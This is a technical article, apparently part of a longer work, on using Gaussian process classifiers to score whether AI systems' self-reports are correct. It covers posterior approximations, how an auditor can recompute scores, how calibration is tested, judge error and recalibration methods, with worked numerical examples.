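The logistic and probit links both rise from 0 to 1 and equal 0.5 at $f = 0$. They differ mainly in how they treat a label that contradicts the other evidence. If the latent value is −6 but the label is "right", the logistic link gives that label a probability of 0.0025, while the probit, rescaled to have the same slope at zero, gives it less than 0.0001. A single mislabelled case can therefore distort the result more under the probit. But Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, found no empirical reason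 to prefer either link.

The probability of a label is $s(y_i f_i)$, because $s(-f) = 1 - s(f)$. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with all $n$ labels:

$$p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\mathcal{N}(f \mid 0, K)\prod_{i=1}^{n} s(y_i f_i).$$

The Gaussian factor is larger for latent values that vary as the kernel specifies, and the product is larger for values that agree with the labels. The constant $Z$, which makes the total probability one, is the marginal likelihood.

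Suppose the training set is a single case labelled "right". Before the label is observed, the latent value at that case has mean 0 and variance 25. Afterwards, its mean is 3.76 and its variance is 10.9. The label makes low values unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish a latent value of 4 from one of 8, since a "right" label is nearly certain under both.

### The latent mean and variance at a new case

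Now let $x_*$ be a new case. Write $k_*$ for the list of its covariances with the training cases, $\hat f$ for the posterior mean at the training cases, and $V$ for their posterior covariance matrix. The latent mean and variance at the new case are

$$m = k_*^\top K^{-1}\hat f,$$

$$v = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top\bigl(K^{-1} - K^{-1} V K^{-1}\bigr)k_*.$$

The first formula extends what the classifier has learned at the training cases to the new case, in proportion to their similarity. The second starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the training cases reduce uncertainty about the new case. If the new case is unrelated to all of them, $k_*$ is zero, so nothing is subtracted and the prediction is the same as the prior.

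With the single training case and a squared exponential kernel, the results depend only on distance:

| Distance from the training case | Latent mean | Latent variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 10.9 | 0.84 |
| One length scale | 2.28 | 19.8 | 0.68 |
| Two length scales | 0.51 | 24.7 | 0.54 |
| Three length scales | 0.04 | 25.0 | 0.50 |

The scores in the last column are averages over the uncertainty in $f$. If the latent value at $x_*$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score is

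$$p = \int s(f)\,\mathcal{N}(f \mid m, v)\,df.$$

With the probit link, this integral has an exact answer. $\Phi(f)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $z$ is less than $f$, so the average of $\Phi(f)$ is the probability that $z - f$ is negative. The difference $z - f$ is Gaussian with mean $-m$ and variance $1 + v$, which gives $p = \Phi\bigl(m/\sqrt{1+v}\bigr)$.

The logistic sigmoid has no such formula, but it is close to a stretched probit. Its slope at zero is 1/4 and the probit's is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,f)$ has the same slope as $s(f)$. Doing the probit calculation with this stretched version and converting back gives

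$$p \approx s\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose the latent mean is 2. The sigmoid alone would give 0.88. With a variance of 0.1, the denominator is 1.02 and the score is still 0.88. With a variance of 10, the denominator is 2.22 and the score falls to 0.71. Numerical integration gives 0.710, so the approximation is good here. The larger variance makes both very high and very low latent values more plausible, but the low values reduce the average more than the high values raise it, because the sigmoid is already near its ceiling.

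The formula gives 0.5 at a latent mean of 0, whatever the variance. If the variance is 0.1, there is good evidence that reports like this one are right about half the time, with a 95% range from 35% to 65%. If the variance is 10, the range runs from 0.2% to 99.8%, so there is almost no evidence about how often such reports are right. Other scores are ambiguous too. A score of 0.71 can come from a latent mean of 0.9 with almost no variance or from a mean of 2 with a variance of 10.

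For a single decision about a single report, the score alone may be enough, since the expected loss depends only on the averaged probability. The variance matters when somebody has to decide whether to collect more labels, which would help much more when the variance is high. It also matters when many similar reports arrive together. If 100 near-identical reports all have a score of 0.5 and a latent variance of 0.1, about half of them will probably be right. With a variance of 10, there is a 49% chance that their true success rate is above 90% or below 10%, so they may nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong.

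Whether the score returns to 0.5 far from the data depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies the latent mean by ten and the variance by 100, if the constant term is negligible. A case with mean 2 and variance 1 has a score of 0.84, and a case ten times as far out in the same direction has a score of 0.96. The score becomes more extreme where there are no data, and only the variance shows that the case is unusual. Kernels based on distance don't have this problem, although in a large representation it is not obvious which cases count as distant.

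### Approximating the posterior

These formulas use the posterior mean $\hat f$ and covariance $V$, which are hard to compute in classification. In regression, where the labels are real numbers with Gaussian noise, the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, so their product is Gaussian too, and its mean and covariance follow from linear algebra. In classification, the likelihood is a product of sigmoids. Multiplying a Gaussian by a sigmoid shrinks one side more than the other, which skews the distribution, and with $n$ labels this happens along $n$ correlated dimensions. Nobody has a general formula for the mean or the total probability of the result.

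Random sampling from the posterior (Markov chain Monte Carlo) gives the right answer if run long enough, but it is slow. In Nickisch and Rasmussen's tests, it took more than 500 times as long as the fastest alternative. Most software instead finds a Gaussian distribution close to the true posterior, using one of several methods that differ in how they define closeness.

The *Laplace approximation* uses the peak of the posterior. Newton's method finds the most probable latent values, and the curvature of the log posterior at that point fixes the covariance:

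$$V = (K^{-1} + W)^{-1},$$

where $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $s(\hat f_i)\bigl(1 - s(\hat f_i)\bigr)$ for the logistic link. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, used this method with the logistic link, and scikit-learn's classifier does the same. Its weakness is that the peak of a skewed distribution can be far from the mean.

*Expectation propagation* replaces each sigmoid with a Gaussian factor and improves the factors one at a time:

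1. Remove the factor for one label from the current approximation.
2. Put the exact sigmoid for that label in its place.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the latent value at that case, which takes only a one-dimensional integral.
4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that reproduces this mean and variance.
5. Repeat for every label until the factors stop changing.

There is no general guarantee that this procedure settles down, but Nickisch and Rasmussen always observed that it did.

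*Variational inference* treats the problem as optimisation. It searches for the Gaussian $Q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior $P$, a measure of mismatch that equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \int Q(f)\,\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f \mid y)}\,df.$$

The integrand becomes very large wherever $Q$ puts probability on values that are very unlikely under $P$. The best $Q$ therefore puts little probability on those values and tends to be too narrow. Nickisch and Rasmussen also tested an older variational method that fits a separate lower bound to each sigmoid. It was much faster but produced an even narrower distribution.

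The training set with one "right" label shows how much the method can matter:

| Method | Latent mean | Latent variance | Score for an identical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3.76 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| Expectation propagation | 3.76 | 10.9 | 0.84 |
| Laplace | 2.29 | 8.1 | 0.75 |

With only one label, expectation propagation computes the mean and variance exactly, but its probability is off by one percentage point because it replaces the skewed distribution with a symmetric one. The Laplace approximation gives a probability ten percentage points too low because it centres its Gaussian on the skewed distribution's peak, at 2.29.

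Nickisch and Rasmussen compared seven methods in 96 trials, which covered every combination of six data sets, eight kernels and both link functions. In each trial, they tried a grid of 256 kernel settings and scored each method by the most information its probabilities gave about the test labels. Laplace scored below the seven-method average in 31 trials, while expectation propagation and direct variational inference never did. Expectation propagation took about ten times as long as Laplace, and direct variational inference took about 150 times as long. In *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification* (2005), Kuss and Rasmussen had earlier checked expectation propagation against sampling and found it "surprisingly accurate".

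The differences barely affected the error rates, because all the Gaussian methods usually got the sign of the latent mean right. In a test of telling handwritten threes from fives, Laplace at one kernel setting made 16 errors on 773 digits, but its probabilities gave only 0.25 bits of information per digit out of a possible 1. If the two digits are about equally common, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the correct digit, even though the classifier was right 98% of the time. Laplace was severely underconfident at this setting, while the variational methods tended to be overconfident. An auditor therefore needs to know which approximation produced a score, and can't tell from accuracy alone whether that approximation worked.

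Nickisch and Rasmussen recommend expectation propagation whenever its running time is acceptable. They add that the choice of approximation matters little when labels are very noisy, because the posterior is then nearly Gaussian. Labels for self-reports may often be this noisy, if the classifier's inputs are similar for right and wrong answers.

### Turning classification into regression

Another option is to transform the labels so that regression works. The crude version runs Gaussian process regression directly on labels of 0 and 1. It is fast and often accurate, but its predictions can fall outside that range and need a separate calibration step. Milios, Michiardi and colleagues proposed a better transformation of the labels in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (2018). It is named after the Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of several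 classes. With two classes, this is the Beta distribution, which Wang and colleagues use in their probe.

Let $\pi$ be the probability that a report is right. For a case with the label "right", the method gives $\pi$ a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + \alpha_\epsilon$ for "right" and $\alpha_\epsilon$ for "wrong". The parameters act as counts: one observation of the class that occurred, plus a small amount $\alpha_\epsilon$ for each class. A Beta variable is also a ratio of two independent Gamma variables,

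$$\pi = \frac{t_1}{t_1 + t_0}, \qquad t_1 \sim \text{Gamma}(1 + \alpha_\epsilon, 1), \quad t_0 \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha_\epsilon, 1).$$

Next, the method approximates each Gamma variable with a log-normal variable, whose logarithm is Gaussian. A Gamma variable with parameter $\alpha$ has mean $\alpha$ and variance $\alpha$. If the logarithm of the log-normal variable has mean $\tilde y$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$, matching the two means and the two variances requires

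$$e^{\tilde y + \tilde\sigma^2/2} = \alpha, \qquad \bigl(e^{\tilde\sigma^2} - 1\bigr)e^{2\tilde y + \tilde\sigma^2} = \alpha.$$

Dividing the second equation by the square of the first leaves $e^{\tilde\sigma^2} - 1 = 1/\alpha$, so

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \ln(1 + 1/\alpha), \qquad \tilde y = \ln\alpha - \tilde\sigma^2/2.$$

Each label has now become two ordinary measurements with Gaussian noise. With $\alpha_\epsilon = 0.01$, the class that occurred gets the value −0.33 with noise variance 0.69, and the other class gets −6.91 with noise variance 4.62. Two Gaussian processes, one per class, fit these measurements by regression. If $S_c$ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances for class $c$, the latent mean and variance at a new case are

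$$m_c = k_*^\top(K + S_c)^{-1}\tilde y_c, \qquad v_c = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top(K + S_c)^{-1}k_*.$$

These are exact solutions of the regression problem, so they don't require searching for a peak or cycling through factors. Since $\pi = e^{f_1}/(e^{f_1} + e^{f_0}) = s(f_1 - f_0)$, the probability depends only on the difference between the two functions. This difference has mean $m_1 - m_0$ and variance $v_1 + v_0$, so the earlier formula for the averaged probability applies. Milios and colleagues compute the average by sampling instead.

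This method approximates the labels instead of the posterior, which can distort the score. Milios and colleagues acknowledge that the log-normal match is inaccurate when $\alpha$ is small, as it always is for the class that did not occur. With a very large number of identical cases, of which 90% are right, the latent variance shrinks to almost nothing and the score should be 0.90. The formulas give 0.90 with $\alpha_\epsilon = 0.1$, but 0.975 with $\alpha_\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.99 with $\alpha_\epsilon = 0.001$. The smallest of these settings therefore makes a 10% failure rate look like 1%.

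Milios and colleagues found that no single value of $\alpha_\epsilon$ was best for all their data sets. The regression's marginal likelihood can't be used to choose the value, because larger values bring the transformed labels closer together and make them easier to fit, whether or not the probabilities improve. They instead chose the value that gave the training labels the highest average log probability. In the example, this rule would give 0.1 from the three values. On their nine data sets, it gave 0.1 once, 0.01 five times and 0.001 three times.

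Wang and colleagues add two adjustments for probing. They shift the prior mean and variance of both functions so that, before any labels, $\pi$ has approximately a Beta$(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ distribution for every case. The user chooses $\epsilon < 1$ if most cases should clearly belong to one class or the other, $\epsilon = 1$ if all probabilities are equally plausible, and $\epsilon > 1$ if probabilities near 50% are typical. A second setting controls how much weight each label adds.

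### Computing cost

The slowest step in all these methods is solving equations with an $n \times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of training cases. The number of operations grows with $n^3$ and the memory with $n^2$. With 1,000 cases, the matrix takes 8 megabytes at standard precision, and an ordinary laptop can handle it easily. With 100,000, it takes 80 gigabytes and requires a million times as many operations. Laplace and expectation propagation solve such equations repeatedly, and any search over kernel settings repeats the whole process for each setting tried.

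*Inducing points* reduce the cost. The idea is to summarise the training data by the values of $f$ at a much smaller number $M$ of locations, and to predict new cases from their similarity to those locations. A common form replaces the full matrix with

$$K \approx K_{nM}K_{MM}^{-1}K_{Mn},$$

where $K_{nM}$ holds the covariances between the training cases and the inducing points, and $K_{MM}$ those among the inducing points themselves. The work then grows with $nM^2$. For 100,000 cases and 500 inducing points, this is 40,000 times less than $n^3$. The price is that the summary can miss detail between the inducing points.

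Milios and colleagues used 200 to 500 inducing points in their main comparison, and for most data sets placed them by clustering the training inputs. On MiniBoo, a two-class problem with about 120,000 training cases, their method took 847 seconds with 400 inducing points, while a standard variational classifier with the same number took about 10,000 seconds. The time saved can be used to add more inducing points, which lowered the error rate on the three data sets where they tried it. Training the standard classifier on small batches of data narrows the speed gap, but their method still converged faster on most data sets.

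An auditor may not need any of this, because labelled self-reports are expensive and the exact matrix calculations are quite practical for a few thousand of them.

### What an auditor can recompute

An auditor can rebuild the classifier and check every score it has issued if the developer provides the training vectors, their labels, the kernel and its settings, the link function and the name of the approximation. With the Beta construction, the auditor also needs $\alpha_\epsilon$, and the calculation should then give the same number on any computer, apart from rounding. The Laplace approximation should be just as reproducible, because the log posterior has a single peak with either link. With inducing points, the auditor also needs their locations and the fitted distribution of $f$ at them, and has to repeat the optimisation to confirm that the developer reported the fit honestly.

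The auditor can also find out which training cases were behind a score. At the peak that Laplace finds, with the logistic link, the latent mean at a new case is exactly

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(t_i - s(\hat f_i)\bigr)\,k(x_i, x_*),$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if training case $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each case contributes its similarity to the new case, multiplied by the gap between its label and the probability fitted to it. In the training set with one case, the fitted probability is 0.908, so the contribution to an identical case is 0.092 × 25, or about 2.29, which is the Laplace mean in the table above.

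Suppose a report gets a latent mean of 2, where three training cases contribute 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the rest add up to −0.2. The auditor can read those three cases and judge whether they resemble the new report and whether their labels were correct. A case's contribution doesn't show what the latent mean would be without it, because removing the case would also change the fitted probabilities of the others. To find that out, the auditor has to delete the case and refit the classifier, which is practical for a training set of a few thousand.

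Inducing points make this harder, because the sum then runs over summary locations that may not correspond to any real case. An ordinary linear probe's score is just as easy to recompute from stored data, but it is a sum over the entries of the activation vector, which mean little to a reader. It also comes without a latent variance.

Recomputing a score can't show that the stored data are genuine. If the vectors are activations, an auditor without access to the network has to trust that the developer recorded them from the model and the cases in question.

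## When the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and how to test it

Recomputing a score only confirms that the developer ran the stated calculation. The argument's second premise also requires that about 90% of the reports with a score of 0.9 are right. Bayesian theory gives a reason to expect this, but only under assumptions that real labels may not satisfy, so an auditor also has to count how many of those reports are right.

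### The Bayesian guarantee

Let $t$ be 1 if a new report is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $D$ stand for the training cases and their labels. The exact score is the conditional expectation of the label:

$$p = P(t = 1 \mid x_*, D) = E[t \mid x_*, D].$$

Since $p$ is a function of $x_*$ and $D$, averaging in two stages gives

$$E[t \mid p = c] = E\bigl[\,E[t \mid x_*, D] \,\big|\, p = c\,\bigr] = E[p \mid p = c] = c.$$

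So a fraction $c$ of the reports with score $c$ are right. The same argument covers any group of reports chosen using only $x_*$ and $D$, such as all those about chemistry, but not groups chosen by looking at the verdicts.

These expectations average over latent functions drawn from the assumed prior and labels drawn from the assumed likelihood, but the auditor's data come from only one latent function. For example, the previous section's batch of 100 near-identical reports had a score of 0.5 and a latent variance of 10. Even if every assumption holds, the share of positive labels in that batch will probably be far from 50%, and only the average over many such batches will be 50%.

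Whether a forecaster should expect to be calibrated depends partly on feedback. Dawid considered a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. If the forecasts are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, the forecaster must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) point out that without such feedback, a coherent Bayesian expects calibration only under a further condition. A classifier trained once and then frozen gets no feedback.

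Dawid thought his theorem was bad news for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated however poor the record looks. Oakes (1985) then proved that no prior is "self-calibrating", meaning calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. For any given forecasting rule, it is easy to construct a sequence that defeats it by making each report wrong whenever its score is at least 0.5 and right whenever its score is lower.

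Deriving a score by Bayesian methods is no evidence that the score is calibrated for a real AI system. Dawid did show that forecasts become calibrated if the model includes the true distribution of the data and the prior doesn't rule it out. He also concluded that a failure of calibration discredits the whole model.

### Wrong kernels and rough approximations

An incorrect length scale is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the training set is a single case labelled "right", the kernel is squared exponential with variance 25, and the link is the probit. The exact probability that a new report is also right is then

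$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{25\rho}{26}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two latent values. If the new case is two length scales away, $\rho$ is 0.14 and the probability is 54%. A classifier whose length scale is three times too long uses $\rho = 0.80$ instead and gives a score of 0.78. Only 54% of the reports with that score will be right. If the length scale is three times too short, the numbers can swap, with a score of 0.54 for reports that are right 78% of the time.

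More labels close to the new case would gradually correct this mistake, but some kernels can't be rescued by any amount of data. Suppose $x$ is a single number that is equally often 0, 1 or 2, and a developer uses a linear kernel with the logistic link. The latent function has to be a straight line, so it can't rise between 0 and 1 and then stay flat:

| Value of $x$ | Reports that are right | Score after unlimited labels |
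|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54% |
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% |

Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, make the general point that Bayesian predictions under a wrong model may stay uncalibrated however much data arrives. To fix this, they tune how much weight the data get until the predictions are calibrated. The model can also be wrong in something other than the function's shape. In a simple example of estimating a Gaussian mean, *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds that a wrong variance alone makes the stated uncertainty too large or too small.

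A wrong model can also pass a calibration test. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats outcomes as independent when each one depends on the one before. A coding agent's mistakes, for instance, might come in runs, so that the next report is right 95% of the time after a right one but only 45% of the time after a wrong one. These rates make 90% of all reports right, so a forecaster who assumes independence settles at 90% and looks perfectly calibrated. Anyone relying on that forecast just after a mistake would be badly misled. An auditor can detect the problem by separately checking the reports that follow a wrong one.

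The proof also requires the score to come from the exact posterior. In the previous section's example with one training case, the Laplace approximation gave 0.75 where the exact probability was 0.85. So even with a correct prior, 85% of the reports that Laplace scored at 0.75 would be right.

Developers can test for this kind of error without any real labels. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, build on a method called simulation-based calibration checking, which works for a classifier roughly as follows:

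1. Draw latent values from the prior at the training inputs and at one new input.
2. Draw "right" and "wrong" labels from those values using the link function.
3. Fit the classifier to the simulated training labels and record its score for the new case.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and check that about 80% of the new cases with scores near 0.8 have the label "right".

Cai and colleagues apply the check to estimates of unknown quantities by looking at where the true value falls among draws from the approximate posterior. In one test, they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, so that a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only 49% of the time. They used simulations to estimate that the posterior needed to be 3.08 times wider, and the widened intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time.

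This check cannot detect a wrong kernel, because the simulated labels come from the same kernel that the classifier assumes. Testing the kernel requires real labels.

### Measured calibration of Gaussian process classifiers

When Milios and colleagues published their Dirichlet method in 2018, they knew of no earlier empirical study of whether Gaussian process classifiers are calibrated. They tested a standard variational classifier and their own method on nine public data sets, six of them with two classes. For most data sets, they repeated the experiment with ten random splits into training and test cases.

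They concluded that both methods tend to be well calibrated. For four of the two-class problems, they sorted the test cases into ten confidence bands and plotted accuracy against confidence, and both methods' curves stayed close to the diagonal. Gaussian process regression on raw 0 and 1 labels gave an S-shaped curve instead, which they fixed by fitting a correction on a fifth of the training data. They also warned against reading much into bands with few cases, such as the middle bands of one data set.

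These results are encouraging, but their precision is limited because Milios and colleagues plotted the expected calibration errors on a scale ending at 0.08 without giving the values. The smallest training set had almost 11,000 cases, far more than most auditors will have for self-reports. None of the data came from AI self-reports, and random splitting made the test cases resemble the training cases.

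In a second experiment, on small training sets, Milios and colleagues invented a function giving the true probability at each input, drew 1,000 training sets from it, and measured how much the fitted probabilities varied between them. With 20 labels, the standard deviation was about 0.17 for the Gaussian process classifier and 0.34 for a maximum likelihood classifier without a prior. With 80 labels, the figures were 0.13 and 0.29. The prior reduced the variation, but a Gaussian process probability fitted to a single training set this small could still easily be 15 percentage points away from the average over training sets.

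The latent variance needs a separate test, because calibrated scores don't establish that the variance is right. The two methods that Milios and colleagues found to be calibrated gave different variances, with a narrower distribution for the Dirichlet method. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a study of clinical prediction models, treats getting the variance right as a second kind of calibration, in which each patient's true probability should look like a random draw from that patient's posterior distribution. The study could test this because its patients were simulated and their true probabilities were known. An auditor of self-reports sees only whether each report was right, and can at best compare the success rates of groups of very similar reports with the spread that the classifier predicted.

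### Running the audit

The auditor doesn't need to know the classifier's prior, or even that it is a Gaussian process. The procedure is the same for any score:

1. Freeze the classifier, including its kernel, its approximation and any later correction of its scores.
2. Draw the audit set at random from reports of the kind that the classifier will score in use. Leave out every case that played a part in training it or choosing its settings.
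3. Get a verdict on each report from a judge who can't see the score.
4. Sort the reports into bands by score, and compute an interval for the share that is right in each band.
5. Compute a proper score, such as the Brier score, and compare it with the result for a constant forecast.

Here is an invented reliability table for 400 reports, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method:

| Band | Reports | Mean score | Share right | 95% interval |
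|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 78% | 69% to 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 | 0.60 | 65% | 52% to 76% |
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 0.30 | 40% | 26% to 55% |

The largest gap is in the bottom band, where the mean score is ten percentage points too low, but chance could easily produce that with only 40 reports. The five-point gap in the top band is better evidence of a problem because the interval excludes 95%. At least one of four intervals would miss by chance 19% of the time, but this gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

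If every report in a band had exactly the band's mean score, the Brier score would be 0.149. Giving every report the overall success rate of 78% would yield 0.170, so the scores are informative even though the highest ones are overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0475, but part of that is the chance error discussed in the opening section, which even perfect scores would have. Chance gaps in different bands can't cancel, because the ECE takes absolute values. If the scores $c_b$ are exactly right, the average result is approximately

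$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\sqrt{\frac{c_b(1 - c_b)}{n_b}}.$$

For the bands in this table, that comes to 0.027, with a standard deviation of about 0.010, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average more than half of the measured error. An auditor can work out this baseline for any audit set by repeatedly drawing artificial verdicts, with the scores as the true probabilities, and computing the ECE each time.

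*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses a Bayesian test that compares the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated with an alternative that has two adjustable parameters, and reports the probability that they are calibrated. If we start from even odds and use a common approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, the scores in the invented table have about a 66% probability of being calibrated. This result seems to contradict the interval for the top band because the test considers all four bands together and penalises the alternative for its extra parameters, which outweighs the evidence from one band. The interval for the top band is more relevant to users who will act only on scores above 0.9.

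### How many labels, and how good

The standard error formula from the opening section can be used to work out how many labels each band needs. With 200 reports and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 0.021, so the 95% interval extends about four percentage points either side. That is enough to distinguish 90% from 80%, but not from 93%.

High scores need many more labels, because the differences that matter are smaller. A system that is right 99% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that is right 98% of the time. To estimate a success rate near 0.99 to within 0.005, the auditor needs

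$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.005}\right)^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}500$$

labelled reports in that band alone, and only about 15 of them will be wrong. The classifier can score every report before anyone labels it, so the auditor can at least direct labels to the bands that matter, as in the stratified audits described earlier.

More labels don't fix a judge who makes mistakes. If 95% of reports are correct and the judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time in either direction, the share marked "right" is

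$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 90.5\%.$$

An auditor who knows the judge's error rate $e$ can correct for this. If the measured share is $m$, the true share is $(m - e)/(1 - 2e)$, which is 95% here. But if the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the true share could be from 93% to 97%, even with a million verdicts. The auditor has to measure the judge's error rate against more reliable verdicts, and that measurement has to be precise when the scores are high.

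The problem is harder to see if the same judge labels both the training cases and the audit set. A good classifier would then learn to predict the judge's labels. Its average score would be 0.905, and the judge would mark 90.5% of the audit set "right", so the two figures would agree even though 95% of the reports are correct.

### Recalibration without a prior

When an audit finds miscalibrated scores, a developer can often correct them using labelled cases outside the training set. The standard methods work on a Gaussian process, an ordinary probe or stated confidence, and they don't assume a prior over functions.

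*Temperature scaling* divides the score's log-odds by a constant $T$, chosen to give the calibration labels the highest probability. A value of $T$ above 1 moves every score towards 50%. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Fitting both to the invented audit gives:

| Original score | Share right | Temperature scaling ($T = 1.29$) | Platt scaling |
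|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 78% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 65% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 40% | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Temperature scaling corrects the top band, but it moves 0.60 in the wrong direction because it pulls every score towards 50%. Platt scaling is within three points everywhere. With either method, the developer has fitted the scores to these 400 reports, so the auditor needs new reports to test the result.

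*Isotonic regression* finds the non-decreasing step function from scores to probabilities that has the smallest squared error, without assuming a formula. Suppose three equally large groups, in order of increasing score, are right 70%, 60% and 90% of the time. The first two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both 65%. Each step equals the observed success rate of the cases in it, so the corrected scores are exactly calibrated on the data used to fit them. They approach calibration on new cases as the fitting data grow. With few labels, the steps follow chance variation. Merging also discards some of the ranking, because merged cases get the same probability.

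*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels instead of a probability. To make sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time:

1. For each of $n$ calibration cases, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.
2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new report, include each label for which the same number is no higher than the threshold.

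With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest number. If it is 0.7, a report with a score of 0.8 gets the set {right}, and one with a score of 0.6 gets {right, wrong}. The proof is that if the new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even if the kernel is wrong and the posterior is badly approximated.

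However, the guarantee applies to all reports taken together, and accuracy can be lower among those given a single label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 reports get the set {right, wrong}, which always contains the truth, and the other 600 get a single label, which is correct for 500 of them. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the single labels are correct only 83% of the time.

A variant that uses only wrong reports may suit an auditor better. The auditor collects 19 reports known to be wrong and uses their highest score as the threshold. By the same argument, a new wrong report has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. If 95% of reports are right, the auditor must label about 380 to find 19 wrong ones.

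| Method | Guarantee if calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process classifier | Calibrated on average, if the prior, the likelihood and the posterior calculation are all correct |
| Temperature scaling | Calibrated with enough labels, if dividing the log-odds by a constant is the right correction |
| Isotonic regression | Approaches calibration as the number of labels grows |
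| Conformal prediction | Sets contain the true label at the chosen rate, whatever the number of labels |

Cases are *exchangeable* if changing their order would not change their joint probability, as with random draws from a single pool. Conformal prediction has the most robust guarantee of the four, but it doesn't give a probability for an individual report. A developer can combine these methods by applying isotonic regression or conformal prediction to the scores of a Gaussian process classifier.

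### Gaussian processes as recalibration maps

A Gaussian process can also recalibrate another classifier. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) uses one to learn the function that turns a classifier's confidence into a corrected probability. The only input is the confidence, which avoids the difficulties of measuring distance in a large representation. Under the prior mean, the original classifier is already calibrated, and the function then moves away from that mean to fit the labels.

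Suppose the original confidence is 95%, and the prior for the corrected log-odds is centred on that value with a standard deviation of 1. If 4 of 5 labelled answers at this confidence are right, the most probable corrected value is 91%. If 40 of 50 are right, it is 83%. The observed success rate is 80% in both cases, but the correction is smaller when there are fewer labels.

Wenger and colleagues report strong results for neural networks that choose among many classes. They also tested five types of classifier on two-class problems, using traffic scenes and scans of lymph node tissue, with 1,000 calibration cases. Most methods performed similarly on these problems, and isotonic regression had an especially low calibration error on the traffic scenes. They recommend a simple method for anyone interested only in two-class problems. Judging whether a self-report is right is a two-class problem,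 so their results give little reason to prefer a Gaussian process for this task.

The prior mean also creates a problem for an audit. Where there are no labels, the corrected confidence falls back to the original confidence. If the original is the AI system's stated confidence, the auditor would be accepting the system's own number where nobody has tested it.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a more elaborate map. They argue that a single correction, which treats the network as a black box, misses overconfidence that builds up from layer to layer. Their method learns a correction from the features at each layer and links these corrections through a shared kernel. It therefore needs access to the network's internals, and it again raises the question of whether distances between representations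 are meaningful.

Lee and Kim compared standard recalibration methods on radar images of vehicles, with training sets of different sizes. Temperature scaling was the most reliable, while isotonic regression helped little and sometimes made calibration worse. This differs from what Wenger and colleagues found, so the best method seems to depend on the data. A Bayesian method that averages over many ways of binning the scores was very sensitive to its prior. With a tenth of the training data, changing one prior setting from 1 to 0.1 reduced its ECE from 0.30 to 0.06, so Bayesian recalibration needs to be tested as much as the scores it corrects.

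### Audit cases and cases in use

All these methods assume that the audit cases are exchangeable with the cases the classifier is later used on, and an ordinary audit can't confirm this. Good calibration on trivia questions is little evidence of good calibration on legal advice. A classifier can also lose calibration when it is applied to a new AI model.

One way to handle changing tasks is to collect a few labels for each new task. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained a small network to correct a language model's confidence using the model's record on labelled examples in the prompt. They trained the network on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on new tasks with four other models. Average ECE fell from 18.3% to 6.1% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method still needs labelled examples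 of the new task, and the remaining errors are large for decisions that depend on whether the confidence is 95% or 99%.

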